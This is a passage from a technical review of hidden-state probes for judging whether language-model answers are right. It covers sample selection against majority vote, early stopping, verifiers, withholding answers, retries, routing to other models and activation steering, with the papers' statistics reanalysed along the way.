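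| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 70 | 70 | 76 | 73 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 12 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 70 | 91 |

When choosing among 12 samples from the 3B model, the probe is 6 points more accurate than random choice but 13 points less accurate than majority vote. Yuan and colleagues do not state how many problems this test used. Even with all 200 of their evaluation problems, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the lead over random choice may be noise, though the larger deficit against majority vote is less likely to be.

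Their check for difficulty explains much of the failure. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and, on the problems with both right and wrong solutions, compared the probe's scores for the two groups. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, d converts to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of either score.

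| Model | Pooled AUROC | Problems with right and wrong solutions | d | Estimated within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.96 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 (cross-validated) | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

So the probe with a pooled AUROC of 0.96 scores a right answer above a wrong answer to the same problem only about two-thirds of the time. On a problem where half of the samples are right, a probe with d = 0.55 would choose correctly from 12 samples about 71% of the time, a gain of 21 points over random choice. The 3B model had both right and wrong solutions on 18 of the 50 problems, or 36%. If all of these were evenly split, the overall gain would be about 8 points, not far from the 6 observed. Majority vote does much better on such problems. If half of the samples agree on the right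 answer and the wrong ones are scattered, the vote is almost always right, because it uses all 12 samples, while the probe's choice depends only on which sample scores highest.

The within-question estimates rest on very few problems, and the paper reports them inconsistently, with d at 0.55 to 0.83 in the main text but 0.13 to 0.69 in the table. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, d was −0.30 on 14 problems, so the probe scored wrong solutions slightly higher than right ones on average.

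There are also reasons to doubt the pooled figure. Another table in the paper gives an AUROC of 0.80 for the same 3B model on 89 solutions. The study's 72B model solved only 33% of the problems, against 62% for the 7B model, yet its probe had the highest AUROC, 0.977. Such low accuracy suggests that many of the 72B model's solutions were cut off or badly formatted. These would count as wrong and would be easy for a probe to detect.

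Difficulty may also explain the paper's claim that the model "knows" from its first step whether its reasoning will succeed. A probe on the model's hidden state at that step scored 0.79, while a classifier that saw only the step's words scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues interpret the difference as knowledge that the model conceals. But the hidden state also carries information about the question, which the text classifier didn't see, so the probe may only have detected that the question was hard.

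### Steering, retrying and patching

Yuan and colleagues tried three other ways of using the signal. In the steering test, they changed the hidden states during generation according to

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's error direction scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the component along that direction, and larger values reverse it. Accuracy on the 3B model rose from 53% to between 55% and 56% for α from 0.5 to 5, then fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model started at 60% and did best at α = 8, with 64%. Changes this small could be chance, and the two models disagree about which strength helps.

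In the retry test, each model reviewed and revised its own solutions. Retrying every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points on both models, and using the probe to choose between the two attempts left accuracy unchanged. Retrying only the wrong solutions raised accuracy by 1 point. Since 40% of the 3B model's solutions and 30% of the 7B model's were wrong, these retries fixed only about 3% of the errors. Even a perfect probe would therefore barely improve accuracy by triggering retries, so this result reflects the models' ability to revise more than the quality of the probe.

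In the last test, Yuan and colleagues used activation patching on problems for which the model had produced both right and wrong solutions. They took hidden states from a right solution and inserted them into a new generation, either replacing the existing states or blending with them.

| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with states from a right solution | 35% | 33% |
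| Blend, 30% from the right solution | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, 50% from the right solution | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

They call this the strongest evidence that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, but replacing and blending are poor tests of that claim. A hidden state from another solution carries everything about that solution at that point, including which step it has reached, so inserting it can ruin the text whether or not the error signal is causal. Subtracting the error direction is a much more specific intervention, and it raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%, an exception to their statement that all four interventions fail. The gain is probably only two problems, from 5 to 7, since all the 7B percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 15. Subtraction produced no gain in the 3B model,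 whose percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 23.

In these results, one probe, trained on 100 solutions, did not beat a vote, but a better probe might.

### Choosing when to stop

The most favourable result that Yuan and colleagues cite involves choosing among answers within a single response, rather than among separate samples. Reasoning models write long working before their final answer, and often reach an answer and then try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated each of these intermediate answers as a candidate. They split the working where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, had another language model label each answer as right or wrong, and trained a small neural network to predict these labels from the hidden state at the end of each attempt. In many cases, their search over settings selected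 a purely linear probe.

The AUROC was above 0.7 on most combinations of model and dataset, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The scores were also fairly well calibrated, with average errors of 0.01 to 0.14. Calibration matters here because the method stops the model at the first intermediate answer whose score passes a threshold.

They tested it with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the larger dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn. Letting the model finish its reasoning gave 88.6% accuracy. Stopping early at a threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and a threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. The probe therefore saved tokens but did not improve accuracy. Yuan and colleagues credit this work with best-of-N selection, but its April 2025 version reports only early stopping.

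Early stopping reached 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that always stops after a fixed number of attempts and uses a similar number of tokens. But a probe that recognised only difficulty would also beat the fixed rule, by stopping early on easy problems and late on hard ones, so this result doesn't show that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Zhang and colleagues found that the probe could predict whether an answer would be correct well before the model had written it. This suggests that difficulty contributes to the probe's score, though how much isn't clear from their results.

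### Verifiers built from hidden states

Other groups have designed hidden-state classifiers specifically for choosing among samples. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a method with no trained weights. For each solution, they subtracted the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, in every layer. They averaged these differences over 10,000 correct solutions to earlier mathematics problems, which had 32 samples each, and ranked new solutions by how close their differences were to this average.

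The tests covered three models on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 64 sampled solutions per question. The table compares the top-ranked solution with a vote among all 64 and a vote among the 16 best-ranked.

| Model and test | Random | Vote of 64 | Top-ranked | Vote of top 16 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
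| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
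| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

Taking the top-ranked solution beats the ordinary vote in four rows, ties in two and loses in three. It does worse than random choice for Polaris-4B on GPQA. Voting among the top 16 beats the ordinary vote in seven rows and never does worse. Since each AIME test has 30 problems, most of those gains are only one problem each. The largest, from 56.7% to 70.0%, is four problems. No single row is strong evidence, but seven gains without a loss make a reasonable case for filtering with hidden states before voting.

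Liang and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning makes right and wrong reasoning easier to separate than imitation training does, because it exposes the model to its own failures. Two imitation-trained models gained little or nothing from reranking their own solutions. But most of the differences behind this claim again amount to about one AIME problem, so it is still a hypothesis.

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIFT, which scores a solution using every token. A linear function of the hidden states from all layers gives each token a reward rₜ and a weight gₜ between 0 and 1. The score is the weighted average Σgₜrₜ/Σgₜ, so the method can learn which tokens to ignore. The training set for each task had 6,000 questions with 8 answers each.

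With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a single sample was right 47.2% of the time. Using SWIFT to choose among samples raised accuracy to 55.4% with 4 samples and 62.6% with 64. The best of six text reward models, which are language models trained to score answers by reading them, reached 53.4% with 64 samples. On questions about what a piece of code does, SWIFT raised the same model's accuracy from 47.6% to 85.0%. The main results don't include a majority vote, which usually improves accuracy on mathematics too, so they show that SWIFT beats the text reward models but not that it beats choosing the most common answer.

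SWIFT includes a comparison missing from the work on hidden knowledge, between the same method trained on the model's hidden states and on its logits. On MATH, the hidden-state version averaged 57.5% and the logit version 52.8% across three models and three sample sizes. Both versions were trained on labelled answers, so access to labels can't explain the difference. The logit version nearly equalled the best text reward model, which averaged 52.9%.

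In August 2026, Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a verifier directly on the comparison that selection requires. HSRM is a small Transformer with about two million parameters that reads the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. Training used 64 solutions per problem and minimised the average of

log(1 + e^−(s_right − s_wrong))

over all pairs of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Recognising difficulty can't lower this loss, because it adds the same amount to both scores.

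Despite this, the within-question AUROC for Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters was mostly between 0.54 and 0.72 on two mathematics sets. Li and Zhu compared HSRM with simple scores, such as total log-probability, output entropy and solution length, for choosing 1 of 8 samples. They picked the best simple score for each model and dataset after seeing the results, which favours the simple scores. HSRM still did better in 12 of 16 cases, tied in 2 and did worse in 2, with differences between −1.6 and +2.4 points. They did not test majority vote either.

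The highest within-question AUROC in the study, 0.88, came from Qwen3-4B in its "thinking" mode when HSRM read only the final answer. Including the long reasoning before the answer lowered the AUROC to 0.67, but accuracy was almost the same, 87.0% against 86.3%. Within-question AUROC covers only questions with both right and wrong samples. When a model answers most questions correctly in every sample, few such questions remain, so even a very good ranking can raise accuracy only slightly.

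### What separates success from failure

Training data probably explain a good part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues' probe was trained on one solution to each of 100 problems. Right and wrong answers in such a set always come from different problems, so a probe can easily learn problem difficulty. The pooled AUROC reached 0.956 with 20 training problems and did not improve with 100. By contrast, HSRM's within-question AUROC on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 0.61 with 25 training problems to 0.72 with 500. Ranking answers to the same question, which selection requires, seems to take more data than reaching a high pooled score.

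CLUE, SWIFT and HSRM all learned from several answers to each question, but this may not be necessary. Orgad and colleagues' probe learned from around 2,000 Math answers, one per question, and still clearly beat majority vote on Math for three of four models. None of these studies varied only the number of answers per question. When Li and Zhu replaced the within-question loss with ordinary right-or-wrong classification, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH-500, so the choice of loss seems to matter less than the data. SWIFT's main results came from ordinary classification, which did best on average among the losses its developers tried.

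The strength of majority voting matters as much as the quality of the probe. Voting fails when the model repeats one mistake, and it is weaker when a right answer can take many forms, because the forms split the vote. Votes may have split this way in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a trained verifier, rather than a probe, on Countdown problems for which 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. Majority voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, and the verifier did so 3.1% of the time. Two sampled programs or essays are rarely identical, so voting may not be possible for them, and a probe has to compete with text reward models instead.

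Most of the favourable evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. On trivia, the earlier gains over the vote were small or negative. CLUE also classified single answers less accurately on WebInstruct, which includes law, finance and the humanities. It was 60.4% accurate on Nemotron-1.5B's answers there, even though it took its averages from WebInstruct's own training questions. The paper's counts seem to show that 68% of those answers were wrong. If so, calling every answer wrong would have been more accurate.

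### The cost of more samples

Selecting from 12 answers takes about 12 times as much generation as giving one. On Qwen2.5-3B, that extra generation brought a gain over greedy decoding of 2 points with Yuan and colleagues' probe and 15 points with the vote.

Nor do extra samples help indefinitely. Going from 8 to 64 samples changed HSRM's accuracy by between 0 and 1.2 points. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a reason for such limits in systems that return an answer once the verifier accepts it. If the verifier accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, the share of accepted answers that are right is

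τp / [τp + f(1 − p)],

however many samples the system draws. A verifier that accepts 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones would return a right answer only 19% of the time on a question where p is 10%.

Choosing the top-scoring answer can become less accurate with more samples, because each new wrong answer is another chance for an undeserved high score. When Ministral-8B answered multiple-choice algebra problems, Eurus-7B, one of the text reward models in the SWIFT comparison, chose a right answer 48.4% of the time from 4 samples and 27.2% from 64. SWIFT's accuracy on the same problems rose from 75.2% to 78.0% over the same increase in samples.

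Scoring samples with a probe takes much less computation than generating them. Li and Zhu estimate that HSRM needs about 100,000 times less computation per solution than a text reward model with seven billion parameters. The reward model chose better answers on the hardest mathematics, but the two were nearly equal on GSM8K. The savings matter most to an operator who already samples several answers and scores them with a large model. An operator who currently generates one answer would first have to generate the extra samples, and could then take a majority vote without training anything.

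## Flagging answers, withholding them and trying again

An operator who generates only one answer per question can still use a probe's score to decide whether to deliver the answer, withhold it, send it to a person, search for evidence, pass the question to a stronger model, or run the same model again. Even a score that reflects only the question's difficulty can help with these decisions.

### Setting the threshold

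A stricter threshold usually makes the delivered answers more accurate but lowers coverage, which here means the share of questions that get an answer. The right balance depends on the costs. Suppose again that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one does harm c, and no answer is worth 0. Delivering an answer that is right with probability p is then worth p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when

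p > c/(1 + c).

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should withhold answers whose probability of being right, p, is below 0.5. If an error does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9. The threshold changes when a person can review answers. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an error is worth −c, and a reviewer always finds the right answer but takes time worth h. Sending an answer to the reviewer is then worth 1 − h, which is better than delivering the model's answer when p < 1 − h/(1 + c). With c = 9 and h = 0.5, the system should send every answer with p below 0.95 to the reviewer and withhold none.

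These rules only work if the score is calibrated. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to answers that are right 70% of the time. In a system with c = 9 and no reviewer, those answers just meet the threshold for delivery, and each one delivered loses 2 units of value on average. The AUROC would not reveal the problem. Scores can also be too low, as they were for the right answers to Gekhman and colleagues' Volvo question.

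Calibration is not enough either. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a probe that scores every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With a few hundred labelled answers from the task, an operator can measure the accuracy at each score and adjust the threshold, but this doesn't improve the ranking.

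### Invented names and facts in long answers

Most probing studies use short answers that make one claim. A long answer to a medical or legal question mixes true and false claims, so a single score for the whole answer is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, by scoring every token as the model writes it.

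To get labels, the researchers had models write detailed answers to thousands of factual prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence on each one and labelled it supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a test with 904 errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia text, the procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the main training set.

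They tested a linear probe and a version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weights. The LoRA version is not strictly a probe, because it changes the model. Without a constraint, the adapters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities kept the score at 71.2% and the AUROC at 0.89.

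The table compares both versions with the best of three output scores: perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled continuations differ in meaning. The training data included neither MATH nor HealthBench, which contains medical prompts.

| Test set and model | Best output score | Linear probe | LoRA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
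| LongFact, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MATH, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long answers, the linear probe leads by 9 to 23 points. On the 8B model's short answers, it has no lead, and token entropy does slightly better on TriviaQA. The probes, unlike the output scores, were trained on labelled data, but that probably doesn't explain the gap on long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked the models whether a given sentence in their long answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning the models on labelled sentences raised it only slightly.

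Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. So the expensive labels for long answers seem to be necessary for detecting errors in long text.

The probes also worked across models. The researchers ran text written by one model through a second model and scored it with the second model's probe. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the second model's own text. The method can therefore be used on text from a closed model by running that text through an open-weight model. The result also suggests that the signal is not mainly a trace of the first model's uncertainty, since the second model produces it just by reading the text. The signal may instead reflect the second model's own knowledge of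 what is plausible, which would fit with the finding that probes on larger models did better.

### What withholding costs

Obeso and colleagues then used the LoRA version to withhold answers on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that these models mostly get wrong. The system stopped and declined to answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The table converts their percentages into answers per 1,000 questions.

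| Model | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 81 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 549 | 96 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 240 | 29 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 544 | 21 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 750 | 13 | 99 |

The system removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use. Whether it is depends on c, the harm an error does relative to the good a right answer does. For Llama-3.3-70B, withholding at this threshold gives up 116 right answers to prevent 454 wrong ones, so it is better than delivering every answer only if c exceeds about 0.26. If c exceeds about 1.02, the 95 remaining errors outweigh the 96 remaining right answers, and the operator would do better to answer nothing. A stricter threshold might suit higher stakes.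 Obeso and colleagues did not try the same rule with token entropy, so the results show that withholding works to some degree, but not that it requires access to hidden states.

Stopping at the first flagged token would not work for long answers. On LongFact, the LoRA version catches 72% of Llama-3.3-70B's invented entities when allowed to flag 10% of the genuine ones. If false alarms are independent, an answer with 20 genuine entities has a 12% chance of having none flagged. It makes more sense to highlight the flagged names for the reader, or to look up only those names.

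### Why a retry often repeats the error

A retry runs the same model on the same question, so the cause of the first error usually remains. For example, Mistral answered "Caerleon" in 29 of 30 samples, so another sample would most likely have given the same answer.

Even without such mistakes, a new attempt at a question the model got wrong is less likely to succeed than an attempt at an average question. In the earlier example, the model gets 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is 50%, but nine in ten of its errors are on hard questions, so a new attempt at a question it got wrong succeeds only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

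Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, measured the fix rate for a very simple kind of error. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers and trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. The probes predicted whether the first digit of the answer would be right with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For sums inside word problems, accuracy was 80% to 90% when the model had to write each step as an equation, and probes trained only on bare sums still reached about 85%. When the model reasoned in ordinary prose, the best probe was 72% accurate.

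Sun and colleagues then used a detector trained on bare sums to trigger retries. In a sample of 685 steps, about half of them wrong, it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. After each flagged step, the system added a remark that the step looked suspicious and let the model redo it. The best wordings fixed 21 of the flagged wrong steps (11.8%) and broke none of the right ones. Telling the model that the step was definitely wrong fixed 9.0% and broke one. With the best wordings, the 200 retries therefore raised the share of right steps by about 3 percentage points. Sun and colleagues did not report how many more word problems the model solved as a result.

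In normal use, the gain would be much smaller, because 94.1% of the model's well-formed steps are already right. If the sample was evenly split between right and wrong steps and the detector kept the same rates, it would flag about 31 wrong steps and 60 right ones in every 1,000. Retries would fix between three and four of the wrong steps. That gain would disappear if retries also made 6% of the flagged right steps wrong. In the test, all 22 right steps stayed right after a retry, but that is too few to rule out a 6% rate. Malformed steps, which the detector doesn't address, are about three times as common as arithmetic mistakes.

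On the bare sums, other probes could read the first digit of the *correct* answer from the hidden state with over 90% accuracy, whether or not the model then wrote it. So the low fix rate doesn't seem to result from a complete lack of information. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model holds partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe learns to refine. For addition, though, a calculator is a better source of the answer than a probe or a retry.

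Harder tasks have given even lower fix rates. Yuan and colleagues' retries fixed only about 3% of the errors in competition mathematics. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks. The model had up to four chances to repair each failed program, and saw its previous code and the error output each time. Of the 266 programs that failed at first, it repaired 14 on the first retry and 6 on the next three, so 1,011 retries produced 20 working programs. A limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt may have made some tasks impossible. Di Cicco had planned to study whether successful repairs shift the hidden states in a recognisable direction, but 14 examples were too few.

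### Which failures another attempt can fix

If an operator could tell which errors are repairable, retries would waste less computation. In October 2026, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested whether probes can identify repairable errors, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They collected wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They split each solution into steps and had the model continue from many of these steps, usually 8 times and sometimes 16, to estimate its chance of still reaching the right answer. They treated a solution as unrecoverable from the point where this estimated chance stayed at or below 10%.

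The table lists the three kinds of failure and how often a correctness probe missed each one by rating the wrong solution at least 50% likely to be right. "Derailed" stands for the paper's label "PIT". The shares come from the 4B model's training data for one of the probes.

| Kind of failure | When the solution becomes unrecoverable | Share of wrong solutions, 4B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
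| Capability gap | Before the first step | 55% | 72% | 80% |
| Derailed | At some later step | 39% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | Never | 5% | 49% | 47% |

The probe was reasonably good, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models and an average calibration error of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger. It missed most failures because right solutions were far more common than wrong ones, and a calibrated score drops below 0.5 only when an error is more likely than not. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also flag more right solutions. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or revised its work, reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77, so the hidden states added little.

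Applying the 4B miss rates to these shares suggests that about 53% of the errors the probe catches are capability gaps and only 9% are near misses. So for more than half of the flagged errors, a retry by the same model would be unlikely to succeed.

A separate classifier, which applies only to solutions already known to be wrong, predicted whether the model lacked the ability to solve the problem or went off track on one it could solve. This would help an operator choose between retrying and using a stronger model. The classifier used a sparse re-encoding of the activations and reached an AUROC of 0.72 for the 8B model, compared with 0.67 for the best method that didn't use hidden states.

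The system would also have to identify where to restart a derailed solution. The fatal step tends to come late, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step at the same relative position, such as three-quarters of the way through. For the 4B model, the rule picked a step within two steps of the fatal one 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a probe trained to find the fatal step. The probe did worse than the rule in all ten runs, although averaging five probes did 2.6 points better than the rule under one of two training settings. For the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

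This doesn't prove that the information is missing from the hidden states. The labels were noisy because each step had only a handful of continuations, and for about half of the solutions, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier one. Subhnil and colleagues did not test retries triggered by a probe. Such retries would probably have limited value, because in their continuations the best chance of success just before the fatal step was usually low.

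### Handing the question to another model

A stronger model may succeed where a retry would fail, and the system can decide to use one before the first model has written anything. Di Cicco trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first program would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881. Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from every dimension of the hidden state. The AUROC was still 0.842, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

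Length is a weak baseline, though. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) also predicted success on LiveCodeBench programming tasks using a classifier based only on which words appear in the question. This classifier reached 0.83 to 0.86 for the three smaller models they tested, while linear probes reached 0.81 to 0.91. Much of the information a probe uses before generation may therefore be available from the question's text alone.

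Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to route each question to one of several models, based on predicted success and cost. On MATH, the router was as accurate as the best single model at 70% lower cost, and savings across their tests ranged from 17% to 70%. Routing mainly saves money, but an operator could spend the savings on improving other answers.

The signal weakened as reasoning got longer. With gpt-oss-20b, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised average accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0%, but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network recovered most of that drop, reaching 0.76. Medium effort gave 91.4% accuracy, so an operator could use it for every question and get nearly the full accuracy without a router.

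Routing also depends on how likely the second model is to be right, which a correctness probe on the first model doesn't measure. If the first model has a chance q₁ of being right and the second a chance q₂, handing over gains q₂ − q₁, but the probe estimates only q₁. A question with q₁ = 0.05 and q₂ = 0.10 gets a low score but gains little from being handed over, whereas one with q₁ = 0.5 and q₂ = 0.9 gains eight times as much. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) makes this point about cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes some questions on. The score's AUROC alone doesn't determine the trade-off between cost and accuracy, so some of the scores the paper tests predict the difference between the two models instead.

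A cascade is only worth using if it beats using the large model for everything. According to *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the large model alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama-3.1-405B, a model that performed relatively poorly on its own but was better at checking its own answers. A good error signal can therefore matter more than the first model's accuracy.

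That signal can also come from sources other than hidden states. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small commercial models graded student work and passed low-confidence cases to larger ones. This cut costs by 49% with GPT models, 76% with Claude and 81% with Gemini, with no statistically detectable loss in grading quality for GPT and Claude. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025), a question goes to a larger model when several small models disagree, a method that needs no training. Probes should be compared with these methods, though a probe has the advantage of needing only one model and one answer.

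Sending more cases to a language model doesn't always reduce errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses probes to classify queries, not to judge answers, and sends uncertain cases to a language model. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases raised the error rate, though these measurements have large uncertainty.

### Bringing in outside information

A second attempt is more likely to succeed when the model has information it lacked the first time. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, telling a model that its answer was wrong was often not enough. Error messages did little to help Di Cicco's 4B model, probably because a message can show where a program failed without showing what algorithm would work. A calculator's result, a retrieved document or a stronger model's answer can supply the missing information.

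Searching for every question is slow and sometimes adds irrelevant text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that search only when the model's uncertainty, measured for example by entropy, passes a threshold. A probe could also trigger the search, and a token-level probe could indicate which name or date to look up. Suppose a long answer contains 30 entities, 6 of them invented. At the LongFact rates of 72% detection and 10% false alarms, the system would make about 7 searches instead of 30 and would check 4 of the 6 invented entities. The evidence for using probes this way seems to be mostly detection rates like these, rather than measured gains in accuracy.

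A model may ignore a retrieved document that contradicts what the model learned in training. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a probe to detect such conflicts from the model's hidden states and marks the conflicting statements so that the model gives them more weight. The extra weight could also make the model more likely to repeat an error in the document.

The source of information can also be another model. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a small model queries a larger "teacher" model when a probe predicts that the small model's reasoning will lead to a wrong answer. The probe's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. Always predicting 0.5 would give 0.25. Part of any gain would come from the teacher, so a fair test of the probe would compare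 it with querying the teacher equally often at fixed intervals.

Probes are least reliable at triggering a search when the model is confidently wrong. A system that searches only after a low score would miss many of the errors based on misleading associations, the kind for which Cheang and colleagues recommended outside sources. To catch these errors, an operator also has to check some high-scoring answers.

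## Changing the activations during generation

Steering changes the model's computation, whereas selecting answers, flagging them and retrying all leave it as it is. If some direction in the hidden states separates right answers from wrong ones, an operator can push the states towards the "right" side while the model writes. This takes one vector addition per token, so if it worked, it would reduce errors with roughly the compute needed for a single answer. Success depends on what the later layers do with the altered state, which a probe's AUROC doesn't measure.

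### The arithmetic of steering

Steering replaces a hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is a direction, usually of length 1, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The direction may be a probe's weight vector, but researchers often use the average hidden state over right answers minus the average over wrong ones. They also choose the layers and tokens at which to add it. In the simplest version, v is the same for every question.

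Researchers were changing activations during generation before the 2024 work on correctness probes. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which shifts activations along directions associated with truthful answers while the model generates text. They reported that this made the output more truthful. Other groups used similar methods to steer sentiment and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request.

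Steering along v changes the score of a probe with weights w by a known amount:

w · h′ + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · v).

If w · v is 1 and the raw score is −1, the probe gives p = 0.27. With α = 2, the raw score becomes 1 and p becomes 0.73, whatever the model then writes. The effect on the answer depends on a different quantity. Let m be the logit margin between the right answer and its closest rival, and let g be the gradient of m, the direction in which a small change to h raises m fastest. For small α,

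m(h′) ≈ m(h) + α(g · v).

Training a probe makes w · h track correctness, but nothing in that training makes v line up with g.

The extreme case is the earlier example of a hidden state with two numbers, where the model uses only x and the probe reads only y. There g · v is 0, so a push along y raises the probe's score without changing the answer. This can happen even when y predicts correctness well, for instance because familiar questions raise both x and y. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) describes directions that change what a model does even where probes can't decode the task from them.

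If adding a fixed vector in a yes-or-no task changes every margin between YES and NO by about the same amount, it does no more than move the decision threshold, which Villuri and colleagues did using only the logits. A fixed vector is even less suitable when there are several options. If the right answer is A on one question and C on the next, a push towards A helps only with the first. To help with both, the vector would have to trigger a more general process, such as more careful checking, that later layers turn into a different correction for each question.

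### Four hundred clinical cases

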